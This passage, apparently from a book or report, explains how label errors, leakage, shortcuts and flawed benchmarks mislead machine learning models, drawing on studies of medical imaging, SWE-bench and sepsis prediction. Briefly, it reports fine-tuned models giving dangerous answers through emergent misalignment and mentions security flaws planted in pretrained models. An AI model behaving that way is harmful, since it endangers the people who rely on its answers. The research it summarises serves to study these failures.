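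A method's breakdown point is the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to push the result as far off as they liked. Suppose a nurse measures five moles as 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8 millimetres wide. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 6 millimetres.

| Recorded widths (mm) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 7, 80 | 20.4 | 6 |
| 4, 5, 6, 70, 80 | 33 | 6 |
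| 4, 5, 60, 70, 80 | 43.8 | 60 |

One lost decimal point is enough to ruin the mean, and a larger typing error would move it further. The mean's breakdown point is therefore 1/n for n values, which approaches zero as the dataset grows. The median of the five values breaks down only when at least three are wrong, and for large datasets its breakdown point is about one half. The median can still move before it breaks down. If the nurse had instead recorded the two smallest moles as 40 and 50 millimetres, the median would have risen from 6 to 8 millimetres.

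Machine learning models are usually trained by minimising the average loss over the training examples. If the loss has no upper limit, as with squared error, a single absurd value can pull the whole model toward it. Developers can limit the influence of any one example by choosing a loss that grows more slowly.

Such a loss would not protect a model from the clinic's 200 wrong labels. They contaminate only 0.2 percent of the whole dataset, far below the median's breakdown point, but 100 percent of the diseased patients from that clinic. The second figure is the relevant one if the model can distinguish that clinic's patients from others. In Huber's mixture, some correct data of every kind also remains, but the clinic's staff replaced the correct labels, so no algorithm could recover them from the file.

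### Experiments with wrong labels

The best-known evidence that models can cope with random errors comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017). Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added randomly labelled images to a fixed set of correctly labelled ones, much as in Huber's mixture. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 random labels for each clean one. At the highest level, only about 11 labels in every 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 for guessing, yet their best network still classified 91 percent of the test digits correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, a network reached 85 percent accuracy with 10 random labels per clean one.

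These results depend on having many correct labels, which a hospital with 20 photographs of a rare melanoma does not have. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The total number of examples needed therefore grew from about 22,000 to about 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The rough square rule predicts a similar increase of about 21-fold, because the added random labels shrink the signal from 1/11 to 1/51.

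Rolnick and colleagues also tested errors with a pattern, using some wrong digits as labels more often than others. Accuracy stayed high as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin. But their wrong labels depended only on which digit an image showed. They did not test anything like a clinic whose labels are always wrong, where the correct label is no longer the most common.

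Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random and patterned errors on a much smaller dataset. Their model, Laya, reads a message and picks an answer from a list, such as the department that should handle a customer's complaint. They trained it on 2,818 examples that a larger language model had written and labelled, and tested it on another 1,065 with unaltered labels. Trained on the original labels, Laya got 86.9 percent right. When they replaced 10 percent of the training labels with random wrong options, accuracy fell by 0.2 points, well within the margin of error. It fell by 3.4 points when they replaced 20 percent of the labels and by 8.7 points when they replaced 40 percent.

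They then made 20 percent of labels wrong in a consistent way, always replacing a given answer with the one the model most easily confused it with. This lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice the drop from random errors at the same rate. The correct label was still four times as common as the wrong one, so in theory the model could have overcome these errors too with unlimited data, but it had fewer than 3,000 examples and did not. Khan and Misri ran each noisy version only once, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether the harm came from concentrating the errors on one wrong answer or from that answer being plausible. Rolnick's group had found that errors toward easily confused digits did, if anything, slightly less harm than errors toward random ones, which suggests that the concentration mattered more.

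The noise also affected Laya's confidence, which on average fell below its accuracy in every noisy run. The formula would lead one to expect this, since it pulls probabilities toward the middle. Part of the effect may have come from the training software, which adjusted Laya's confidence using some of the corrupted labels. For a screening rule with a 2 percent threshold, this kind of shift can matter more than the loss of accuracy.

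Random errors can also lead a model to rely on the wrong feature. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* describes an experiment with coloured digits in which colour predicted the recorded labels during training, but this relation was reversed in the test. A feature that predicts the label in the dataset but has no lasting connection with it is called a shortcut. With random errors in fewer than 10 percent of labels, the digit's shape predicted the recorded labels better than colour did in training, and ordinary methods worked well. Above 20 percent, colour was the better predictor, so a model that fitted the training data as closely as possible would rely on colour.

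Something similar could happen in a hospital that moves patients to a ward with its own scanner after a doctor records pneumonia. The scanner used depends on the recorded diagnosis, even when it is wrong, while the appearance of the lungs depends on the patient's actual condition. If the recorded diagnosis is the training label, each random mistake by a doctor makes the lungs slightly less useful for predicting the label but leaves the scanner just as useful.

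### Language models and wrong answers

Language models first learn to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a very large body of text. Random noise does very little harm at this stage. *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025) found that making 5 percent of the text random raised the prediction loss by only 0.2 percent. Even with 20 percent noise, the loss kept falling as training went on.

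Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. The evidence conflicts on how much harm errors do at this stage. *Shape of Thought* (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Gemma-2B, on worked solutions to mathematics problems. Between 25 and 100 percent of the solutions contained invented formulas and false steps that led to wrong answers. Accuracy declined steadily as this share rose, but moderate shares did no substantial harm. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) fine-tuned the much stronger GPT-4o and found that technical performance and safety dropped sharply when only 10 percent of the examples were incorrect.

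The models' starting points may explain much of this difference. Gemma-2B had a lot to learn from the correct solutions, while GPT-4o already gave near-perfect answers in the fields tested, so further training could improve its answers only slightly but could make them much worse. The kind of error probably mattered too. In the GPT-4o experiments, subtle mistakes in the training data were especially likely to produce dangerous answers, and some of the harm was "emergent misalignment", harmful behaviour that extends beyond the subject of the bad examples. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* concludes that it may be best to avoid unnecessary fine-tuning for safety-critical uses.

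The effect of data errors is most disputed in a third stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, a program compares its final answers with a reference answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce the attempts that matched. A wrong reference answer can leave correct solutions unrewarded or reward incorrect ones, which *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls false negatives and false positives.

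*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found that training still worked well when 60 percent of the reference answers were randomly wrong. When 90 percent were wrong, leaving about 120 correct answers and 1,100 wrong ones, the model did worse than after training on a single correct example. Other researchers reported that training worked nearly as well when all the reference answers were wrong, which would suggest that careful labelling has little value.

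Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked the dataset behind one of these reports and found that many of its "incorrect" answers were correct, including eight in a random sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers but the original file listed only one, and in other cases the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in a different format. After removing 16.4 percent of the data, they had 12,769 problems whose reference answers were wrong. A model trained on these scored 8.5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics tests than one trained on correct answers, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format. With a mixed dataset containing 10 percent wrong answers, the score was 1.5 percent lower.

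The source of the wrong answers also seems to matter. If a reference answer is a random number that none of the model's attempts match, all the attempts score zero. The usual algorithm compares each attempt with the average of its group, so that problem neither helps nor harms the model. The wrong answers in Zhu and Kang's dataset came from the same model they went on to train, so it was already likely to make those mistakes. The model received more than twice as much reward on them as on the correct answers, and training reinforced its own errors. Random answers are harmless only when mixed with correct ones, however. When every reference answer was random, the model ended up worse than before training.

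Real human errors did comparable harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples by hand from BIRD, a dataset for teaching models to turn questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them, with one person proposing each correction and another verifying it. Across five models, accuracy was 5 to 12 percent lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected version. Zhu and Kang also tried five improved algorithms on mathematics data with half of the answers wrong, and none did much better than the basic algorithm. Some of these methods assume that errors occur at random and at a known rate, but in practice hard or ambiguous questions are more likely to have wrong answers.

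### Gaps, duplicates and automatic cleaning

Researchers have compared the effects of wrong labels and other flaws in tables of records, such as loan files. Mohammed, Budach and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of data quality on machine learning performance on tabular data*, tested 19 algorithms on data they had damaged in six ways: inconsistent spellings, missing values, inaccurate inputs, wrong labels, duplicates and unbalanced classes. They damaged the training data, the test data or both, to imitate the different points at which bad data can enter.

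*The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the study, covered 15 algorithms and nine datasets. For most classification algorithms, flipping up to 20 percent of training labels lowered the F1 score by no more than 10 percent. When the share of correct labels fell to one divided by the number of classes, the models did worse than a baseline that guessed according to how common each class was. That share is close to the limit in the theory, where the correct label can no longer be told apart from the wrong ones. Duplicates and inconsistent spellings had little effect, except in small datasets. In a dataset of 1,000 German loans, duplicates noticeably hurt a neural network because each repeated record carried too much weight.

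All of this damage was artificial and mostly random. Budach and colleagues deleted values regardless of what they were, so their results don't apply to cases like the medication tracker in the previous section, where the gaps may have been a sign that a patient was getting worse.

In *CleanML*, Li, Rao and colleagues (2019) tested whether cleaning 14 real datasets with automatic tools improved seven kinds of model. Most of the datasets were used with the errors they already contained. They repeated each comparison with 20 random splits and counted a change only if it was statistically significant.

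| What the team cleaned | Helped | Hurt | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing values (filled in rather than deleted) | 49% | 24% | 27% |
| Outliers | 31% | 8% | 61% |
| Inconsistent entries | 12% | 0% | 88% |
| Duplicates | 11% | 22% | 67% |
| Wrong labels in training data | 19% | 22% | 59% |

(For outliers, inconsistent entries and duplicates, the figures also include comparisons in which the team cleaned the data given to a finished model.)

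Automatic cleaning of training labels thus hurt slightly more often than it helped. The most likely reason is that the tools make mistakes. Software that looks for duplicates deletes some records that are merely similar, and software that looks for wrong labels changes some that were right. Most of these comparisons also used labels with only 5 percent random errors in one or more classes. Models tolerate such errors well, so cleaning could do little to improve them. Only one dataset, of clothing, had naturally occurring label errors. For that dataset, correcting the labels by hand produced a better model than the best automatic method did. A single dataset is weak evidence, but this result agrees with the one for BIRD.

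### When cleaner data make a model less robust

Cleaner data can make a model worse. The eye-disease models in the previous section failed on dusty images after training on spotless ones. If the developers had started with a mixed collection and removed the dusty images, they would have raised its average image quality but lost the examples the models needed.

Noise in the inputs can help a model where noise in the labels would not. A dusty photograph of a diseased eye, labeled "diseased", shows the model the right answer for a kind of image it will encounter, while a wrong label trains it to give a false answer.

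The mathematics is simple for a linear model, which predicts y by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results, written w·x. Suppose a developer adds independent random noise η to every input during training, with mean zero and variance σ². The expected squared error becomes

E[(w·(x + η) − y)²] = (w·x − y)² + σ²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²)

The first term is the ordinary error, and the second penalizes large weights. The model therefore does best by spreading its reliance over many inputs, so a speck that alters a few pixels can change the prediction only a little. Image models are far from linear, so the equation is at most a rough guide for them.

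Experiments on tables of records support the same idea. Budach and colleagues found that missing values did the most damage when they appeared only in the test data, where some classifiers did worse than always guessing the most common class. Models trained on data with missing values performed better when the test data had them too. The same was true of inaccurate inputs for models that predict quantities such as house prices. Classifiers could be trained with up to about 40 percent of values missing without a significant loss in performance. Filling in or deleting every gap in the training data may therefore hurt a model whose live data will have gaps.

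*The effects of mismatched train and test data cleaning pipelines* (2025) reports on more than 6,000 models that predict quantities. Cleaning the training and test data in different ways sometimes improved the test score and could change which model a developer would choose. A better score doesn't show that the mismatch would help in real use, where the incoming data may have different flaws.

Adding noise deliberately has its own risks. Tiny red dots on the retina are an early sign of diabetic eye disease, so a model trained to disregard every small speck might disregard these too. The dust also has to be equally common in healthy and diseased eyes. If most of the dusty pictures came from a busy hospital with many sick patients, the model could learn to treat dust as a sign of disease. Artificial specks also may not look much like real ones. A few of the teams that Sambasivan and colleagues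 interviewed added noise to their training images, but interviews can't show how much it helped. To measure that, a team would need real photographs of healthy and diseased eyes taken through a dusty lens, with diagnoses that a doctor had confirmed after cleaning the lens.

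## Why the usual test does not reveal bad data

Testing often misses flaws in the data because the held-out test set usually comes from the same collection as the training set. It therefore tends to have the same gaps and labelling mistakes, and a model can score well because it has learned them.

### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose that 3 percent of the labels in a set of mole photographs are wrong, all because doctors recorded one type of melanoma as "no cancer". If the set is split at random into training and test halves, about 3 percent of the labels in each half will be wrong. A model that learns to repeat the doctors' mistake can match every test label and score 100 percent, though it is wrong about roughly 3 percent of the moles. A model that classifies every mole correctly scores only about 97 percent, because its correct answers on the mislabelled moles count as errors.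 A developer who chooses the model with the higher score will therefore deploy the one that misses melanomas.

With two possible answers, the size of the error is easy to work out. Let e be the share of test labels that are wrong, and c the share of those on which the model repeats the wrong label. The model gets undeserved credit on a share ec of the test set and loses deserved credit on e(1 − c), so

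measured accuracy − true accuracy = ec − e(1 − c) = e(2c − 1)

If the errors are random, nothing in the photographs predicts them, so a good model rarely repeats them. Then c is close to 0, and the model looks about 3 points worse on the test than it is. If the errors follow a pattern, c rises toward 1 as the model learns the pattern, and the model looks up to 3 points better than it is.

A bigger test set doesn't help reveal bad data. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 photographs would shrink the margin of error on a score of 97 percent from about 1.1 points to 0.1, but the score would still measure agreement with the doctors' records.

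Gaps in the training data also carry over to the test data. Andrew Ng's letter *Why AI Projects Fail, Part 3* describes an example from radiology. A model trained and tested on X-rays from a top research hospital can match a radiologist there. At an older hospital, whose machines produce different-looking images, the same model can miss conditions, even though a human radiologist could work at either hospital.

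### Wrong answers in public tests

Researchers compare models on shared public tests called benchmarks, which people often assume are cleaner than everyday data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten of the most widely used benchmarks, covering images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged labels that looked wrong, and five paid online workers independently reviewed each flagged example. In the two largest datasets, they reviewed only a sample of the flagged examples. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

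On average, at least 3.3 percent of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15 percent in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1 percent in QuickDraw, a set of 50 million sketches. In ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, 2,916 of the 50,000 test labels were wrong, or nearly 6 percent.

These figures are minimums because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet photographs, they found problems with 16 percent of the labels, which led the team to estimate that closer to 20 percent of all ImageNet test labels are wrong. That estimate uses a broad definition of "wrong", since more than half of the unflagged photographs with problems showed two things but had a label for only one.

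Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 image models. Removing the wrong labels left the overall ranking largely unchanged, so errors on this scale probably don't invalidate most comparisons on ImageNet. But on the 1,428 photographs where the workers had agreed on a better label, the ranking nearly reversed. NASNet, a large model, came first when scored against the original labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to predict some of ImageNet's labelling mistakes, like the model that scored 100 percent on the moles.

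The reversal may be somewhat exaggerated. The algorithm used another model, ResNet-50, to flag labels, and a photograph counted as correctable only if the workers preferred the label the algorithm suggested. This favours models whose predictions resemble ResNet-50's, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. Still, wrong labels could make the worse model look better in messier datasets. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that if correctable errors made up 9 percent of the test set instead of 2.9 percent, ResNet-18 would be more accurate than ResNet-50, but the original labels would still favour ResNet-50.

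Benchmarks for language models can be wrong in other ways. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, a model reads a description of a software bug and writes a fix. The model passes if its fix satisfies hidden automatic tests, which take the place of labels. OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

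OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the reasons. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand one particular implementation and reject other correct ones | 35.5% |
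| The tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one case, the tests imported a function named "get_annotation", but the description never mentioned that name, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

OpenAI audited only problems that o3 found hard, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4 percent of the 500. If nobody could solve those from the description alone, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models had already reached 80.9 percent.

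Some models also seemed to know the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only" that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the software version that introduced the setting. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions word for word. The problems come from public software projects, which many companies use as training data.

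These two faults make each other worse. An unfair test fails a model that works from the description but passes one that has memorized the original fix, so a rising score may mean only that newer models were trained on more of the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Leakage

Training on the answers to a test is an example of data leakage, in which a model gets information it wouldn't have in real use. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) collected 20 reviews of machine-learning research from 17 fields, including medicine, genomics and computer security. All 20 reported leakage, and they identified a total of 329 affected papers. The reviews were not a systematic sample, so they can't show what share of all research is affected. The true number is probably higher, because most of the reviews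 checked only the papers' text, not their code.

Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types of leakage, in three groups:

- Researchers fail to keep the training and test sets apart. They may have no separate test set, leave duplicates on both sides of the split, or use the whole dataset to fill in missing values or choose the model's inputs.
- The model uses an input that it shouldn't have. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients were taking drugs for high blood pressure.
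- The test set doesn't match the claim. Its cases may be older than the training data, come from the same patients, or be unusually easy. One study of autism diagnosis left out the borderline cases, which are often the hardest.

Test results can be misleading if a developer duplicates data before setting some aside for testing. Suppose a developer has too few photographs of a rare melanoma, so they put five copies of each into the collection and then set aside a random fifth of it for testing. For any copy in the test set, the chance that the other four are there too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. So about 99.8 percent of the melanoma photographs in the test set have an identical copy in the training set, and a model that has only memorised them will seem to recognise the disease. The developer can avoid this by splitting the collection before copying the photographs.

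Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined research on predicting civil wars to see how much leakage can change a conclusion. They found 12 papers that tested their models on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models predicted wars better than logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, and all four had leakage. In one, the researchers filled in missing values for the training and test data together. Two wrongly reused a dataset with missing values already filled in, and one used inputs that were close proxies for civil war.

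When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the advantage disappeared in three of the papers and shrank from 0.14 to 0.01 in the fourth, measured by AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen positive case, such as a year in which a war began, than to a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

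Nobody could have found these errors from the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan propose that researchers publish a form explaining why their test set is separate from the training data, why each input is legitimate and why the test cases match the claim. This would make mistakes easier to challenge, but readers would still need the code and data to check the answers.

### Shortcuts

A developer can keep the training and test sets strictly apart and still get a misleading score if both contain the same shortcut, like the scanner in the earlier pneumonia example. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied chest X-ray models that several teams had reported early in the pandemic as detecting COVID-19 with high accuracy. Many of the teams had taken their positive and negative images from different places, so anything that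 distinguished the sources also predicted the disease.

DeGrave and colleagues rebuilt such a dataset. Its 112,120 negative images came from one American hospital, and its 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites. They trained a standard image model on it, with no patient's X-rays in both the training and test sets. The model did very well on held-out images from the same dataset but lost half of its predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia in Spain.

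The second dataset, of Spanish images, took its positive and negative cases from the same region, so the team expected fewer shortcuts. But a model trained on it also did well on its own test set and poorly on the first dataset's. Simpler models had the same problem, as did models tested on a version of the Spanish data that counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in the image.

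The team looked at which parts of each image most affected the model's answer. These sometimes included the lungs, but often also the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The style of these letters differed between the sources. The team then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. On the negative image, the new marker raised the model's estimated odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold, much more than swapping random patches of the same size usually did. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the estimated odds.

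More data doesn't necessarily fix this, because new images from the same sources repeat the same clues (*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, 2025). Careful collection can help. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used models built to detect particular shortcuts and found that image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases in COVIDx, a popular early dataset assembled by computer scientists. Three datasets assembled by medical professionals had neither shortcut, though they could still contain others, such as markers or the position of the patient.

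### Models that the test cannot tell apart

In the COVID-19 datasets, the shortcuts predicted the labels so well that ordinary training favoured a model that used them. In other cases the data favour neither a good model nor a bad one, and the developer gets one or the other by chance. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data. These models may behave very differently in use.

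They illustrate this with a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others, and D the average number of days for which people stay infectious. At the start, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Early case counts reveal this difference but not the two numbers behind it. For example:

| | Forecast A | Forecast B |
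|---|---|---|
| β (per day) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| D (days) | 10 | 2 |
| Early growth rate, β − 1/D | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| People infected by each early case, R = βD | 3 | 1.4 |
| Share of population infected at the peak, 1 − (1 + ln R)/R | 30% | 4.5% |

Both forecasts fit the early weeks equally well, so epidemiologists can't choose between them by testing on held-out days from those weeks, even though one predicts a peak more than six times as high as the other. They need other evidence, such as how long patients stay infectious.

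D'Amour and colleagues found similar behaviour in image models. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. The 50 models averaged 75.9 percent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They averaged 19.7 percent on heavily pixelated copies of the same photographs, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A model's score on the ordinary test was not a reliable guide to how well it would handle the pixelated copies.

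The team then trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions' scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two versions gave nearly the same risk estimates for images from the four camera types in the training data, but clearly different ones for images from the new type. In a similar experiment with skin conditions, accuracy on one skin type varied more between versions than chance would easily explain, but the team describes this result as exploratory.

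So approval of one model shouldn't automatically extend to its replacement. A hospital could retrain its eye model on the same images, get the same test score and end up with a model that does worse on the new camera.

### Evidence from hospitals

A model used in hundreds of American hospitals shows that good internal results can mislead. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released it in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model performed worse than in the company's own tests when other researchers carried out external validations, meaning tests on patients from outside the development data. A 2021 study and several later ones found that it was poor at telling patients who would develop sepsis from those who would not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues,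 2026) reports that the model's AUC in external validations ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest several reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. One is that the model's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors order when they suspect an infection. The model could therefore raise a patient's score after a doctor had already noticed the problem. In old records this would look like a successful prediction, but it would be little use as a warning. The labels used to judge the model also didn't follow clinical criteria for sepsis, and the model may not have suited hospitals unlike those where it was developed.

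Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model, addresses these problems and lets each hospital adjust it to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems, all of which had made this adjustment:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC in the four health systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
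| Share of flagged visits with sepsis, when the model catches 60% of cases | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better in every health system, and its results roughly matched the AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But as of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Even the better figures don't cover all sepsis cases. The study left out patients who developed sepsis within their first hour in hospital and had no blood count yet, because the new model can't score them reliably. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan, so catching 60 percent of the remaining cases there means catching only about 42 percent of the total.

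Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they gave each stay a single score, as most studies do, the AUC was 0.86. But the model issues a new prediction every 15 minutes, and nurses and doctors have to deal with each alert as it comes. When the team checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62. There were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with 6 when they counted by stay.

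The usual method overstates the model's performance in two ways. For patients with sepsis, it counts only the last eight hours before onset, so it ignores earlier false alarms. Patients without sepsis also tend to go home sooner, which gives the model fewer chances to raise a false alarm about them. When Wong and colleagues scored individual predictions, the AUC dropped less, to between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours, but their hospitals had adjusted the model and they calculated the figure differently.

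Both studies also share a flaw with the data developers train on. They count a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case, the studies count the patient as not having sepsis and score the model as correct for missing it too. In Wong's study, the model's own alerts may have influenced these orders, which could have made the model look more accurate. Tuttle's hospitals avoided this by running the model without showing its predictions to staff. Wong's hospitals couldn't do the same because they already relied on sepsis alerts to care for patients.

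### Better tests and what they cost

The easiest improvement is to report results separately for different groups of patients, because it needs no new examples. In Tuttle's study, the overall AUC was 0.86, but it was 0.75 for patients over 69, who accounted for more than half of the sepsis cases. At the threshold that Epic recommended for initial evaluation, the model caught 67 percent of cases in this group but only 35 percent in patients under 34. Developers need to know each patient's group, though, and results are uncertain for small groups, such as the youngest, which had only 54 cases of sepsis. A breakdown also uses the same labels as the overall score, so it won't reveal a labeling mistake that affects every group.

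Splitting the data by patient, hospital or date takes more planning. Keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split ensures that the model isn't tested on patients from its training data. Training on some hospitals and testing on another can expose shortcuts tied to a particular scanner or ward, and testing on later cases shows whether the model still works when conditions change. Ng's letter describes a factory inspection system that got worse when the lighting changed after a month of data collection. Splitting that month's data by date would not have revealed the problem.

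These splits also leave fewer independent cases to test on. One of the civil-war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan examined had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test set. Its AUC was 0.85, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, and the model was not significantly better than the alternatives. A split by source is impossible when one source supplies all the COVID-19 cases and another all the healthy patients, because holding out either leaves a test set with only one kind of patient.

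Stress tests check for particular weaknesses. Some change the whole test set, as D'Amour's team did with pixelated images. Others, like DeGrave's experiment with the markers, change one detail of an example and check whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. A small change can reveal a shortcut that an average score would hide, and it needs few new labels if the correct answer stays the same. But someone has to think of the weakness first, and artificial damage may not resemble what happens in use. A model that works on images with simulated blur may still fail on images from an old scanner.

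External validation is the most realistic of these tests and usually the most expensive. Wong's study needed months of records from several hospitals and a common definition of sepsis. External validation can catch problems developers never thought to look for, but it won't catch a shortcut that also works at the new site. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both datasets, for example, a model can gain accuracy in both by recognising a patient's sex from the X-ray. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could still identify some such features at new hospitals, so shortcuts may also explain part of the performance that remained in their external test.

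A good result at one hospital doesn't guarantee one at another. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, the four health systems in Wong's study needed alert thresholds that ranged from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases or receive far more alerts than it expected.

A good score on one measure of reliability also does not guarantee a good score on another. AUC, for example, depends only on how a model ranks patients. If a programming error halved every estimated risk, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40 percent risk would appear to have a 20 percent risk. A doctor who treats patients above 30 percent would then not treat that patient.

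Experiments suggest that this independence is common. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, summarises a study in which a Stanford team tested more than 500 image models on recognising animals, classifying cancer and identifying land use. The team measured accuracy on familiar data, accuracy on slightly different data, the ability to flag very unfamiliar inputs, the match between confidence and accuracy, and resistance to tampering. Most changes to training improved only one of the five. Adding edited copies of images, for example, affected how well models handled slightly different data but did not clearly help them flag unfamiliar inputs or match their confidence to their accuracy.

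The main exception was pretraining, in which developers train a model on a large, general dataset and then adapt it to the task. This improved the team's combined reliability score by more than 10 percent, though it slightly lowered accuracy on familiar data. But developers often adapt models that someone else has pretrained, and they may not know where the original data came from or whether anyone has planted a security flaw in the model.

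## Incentives, skills and divided responsibility

Many of the failures described so far have well-known remedies. Developers can measure how often annotators agree, keep all of a patient's images on one side of a split, and ask a doctor or a ranger what the records leave out. Interviews with people who build AI systems suggest some practical reasons they often skip these steps. Their careers depend on other work, university courses rarely teach the skills, and in large organisations the data passes through so many teams that no team is responsible for all of it.

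### Data cascades

The largest of these interview studies is the one by Sambasivan and colleagues cited earlier. The researchers, all at Google, interviewed 53 practitioners for about 75 minutes each between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 worked in India or on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. More than half worked at start-ups, and the most common field was health.

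The study introduced the term data cascade for a chain of events in which an early data problem causes growing harm later on. By the researchers' count, 92 percent of the practitioners had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3 percent had met two or more in a single project. Four things set the cascades off:

| Trigger | All 53 | India (23) | East and West Africa (14) | United States (16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
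| A brittle physical world | 54.7% | 13 people | 6 people | 10 people |
| Too little expertise in the field of use | 43.4% | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| Poor documentation across organisations | 20.8% | 4 | 5 | 2 |

(The team published percentages for each region, and the head counts follow from them.)

"Brittle" here means that equipment and surroundings change after a team collects its data. In India, a slight movement of a roadside camera could stop a system from detecting traffic violations. A landslide model that compared earlier and later images of the same place mistook new houses, roads and vegetation for landslides. These cascades took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use.

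Poor documentation was a less common trigger but could do just as much damage. A US medical robotics team lost four months of data because its collaborators changed the format without understanding the context, and nobody had kept notes explaining the records.

Eight of the 14 practitioners in Africa had problems with conflicting rewards, compared with two of the 16 in the United States. This is probably because the Americans mostly used existing sources, such as satellite images and public datasets, while most of the others had to collect data from scratch through partner organisations. The groups are small, so the regional differences are rough.

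The 92 percent figure also has limits. The researchers recruited participants through developer communities, professional networks and personal contacts, and people with bad experiences may have been more willing to take part. They relied on what participants told them because the pandemic prevented them from watching anyone work. The figure is a share of participants, not projects, so it can't show how often projects go wrong. It could be too low, since participants couldn't report cascades they hadn't discovered. The study had no comparison group of teams working under different incentives, so it can't prove that incentives caused the problems.

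### How the poaching cascade grew

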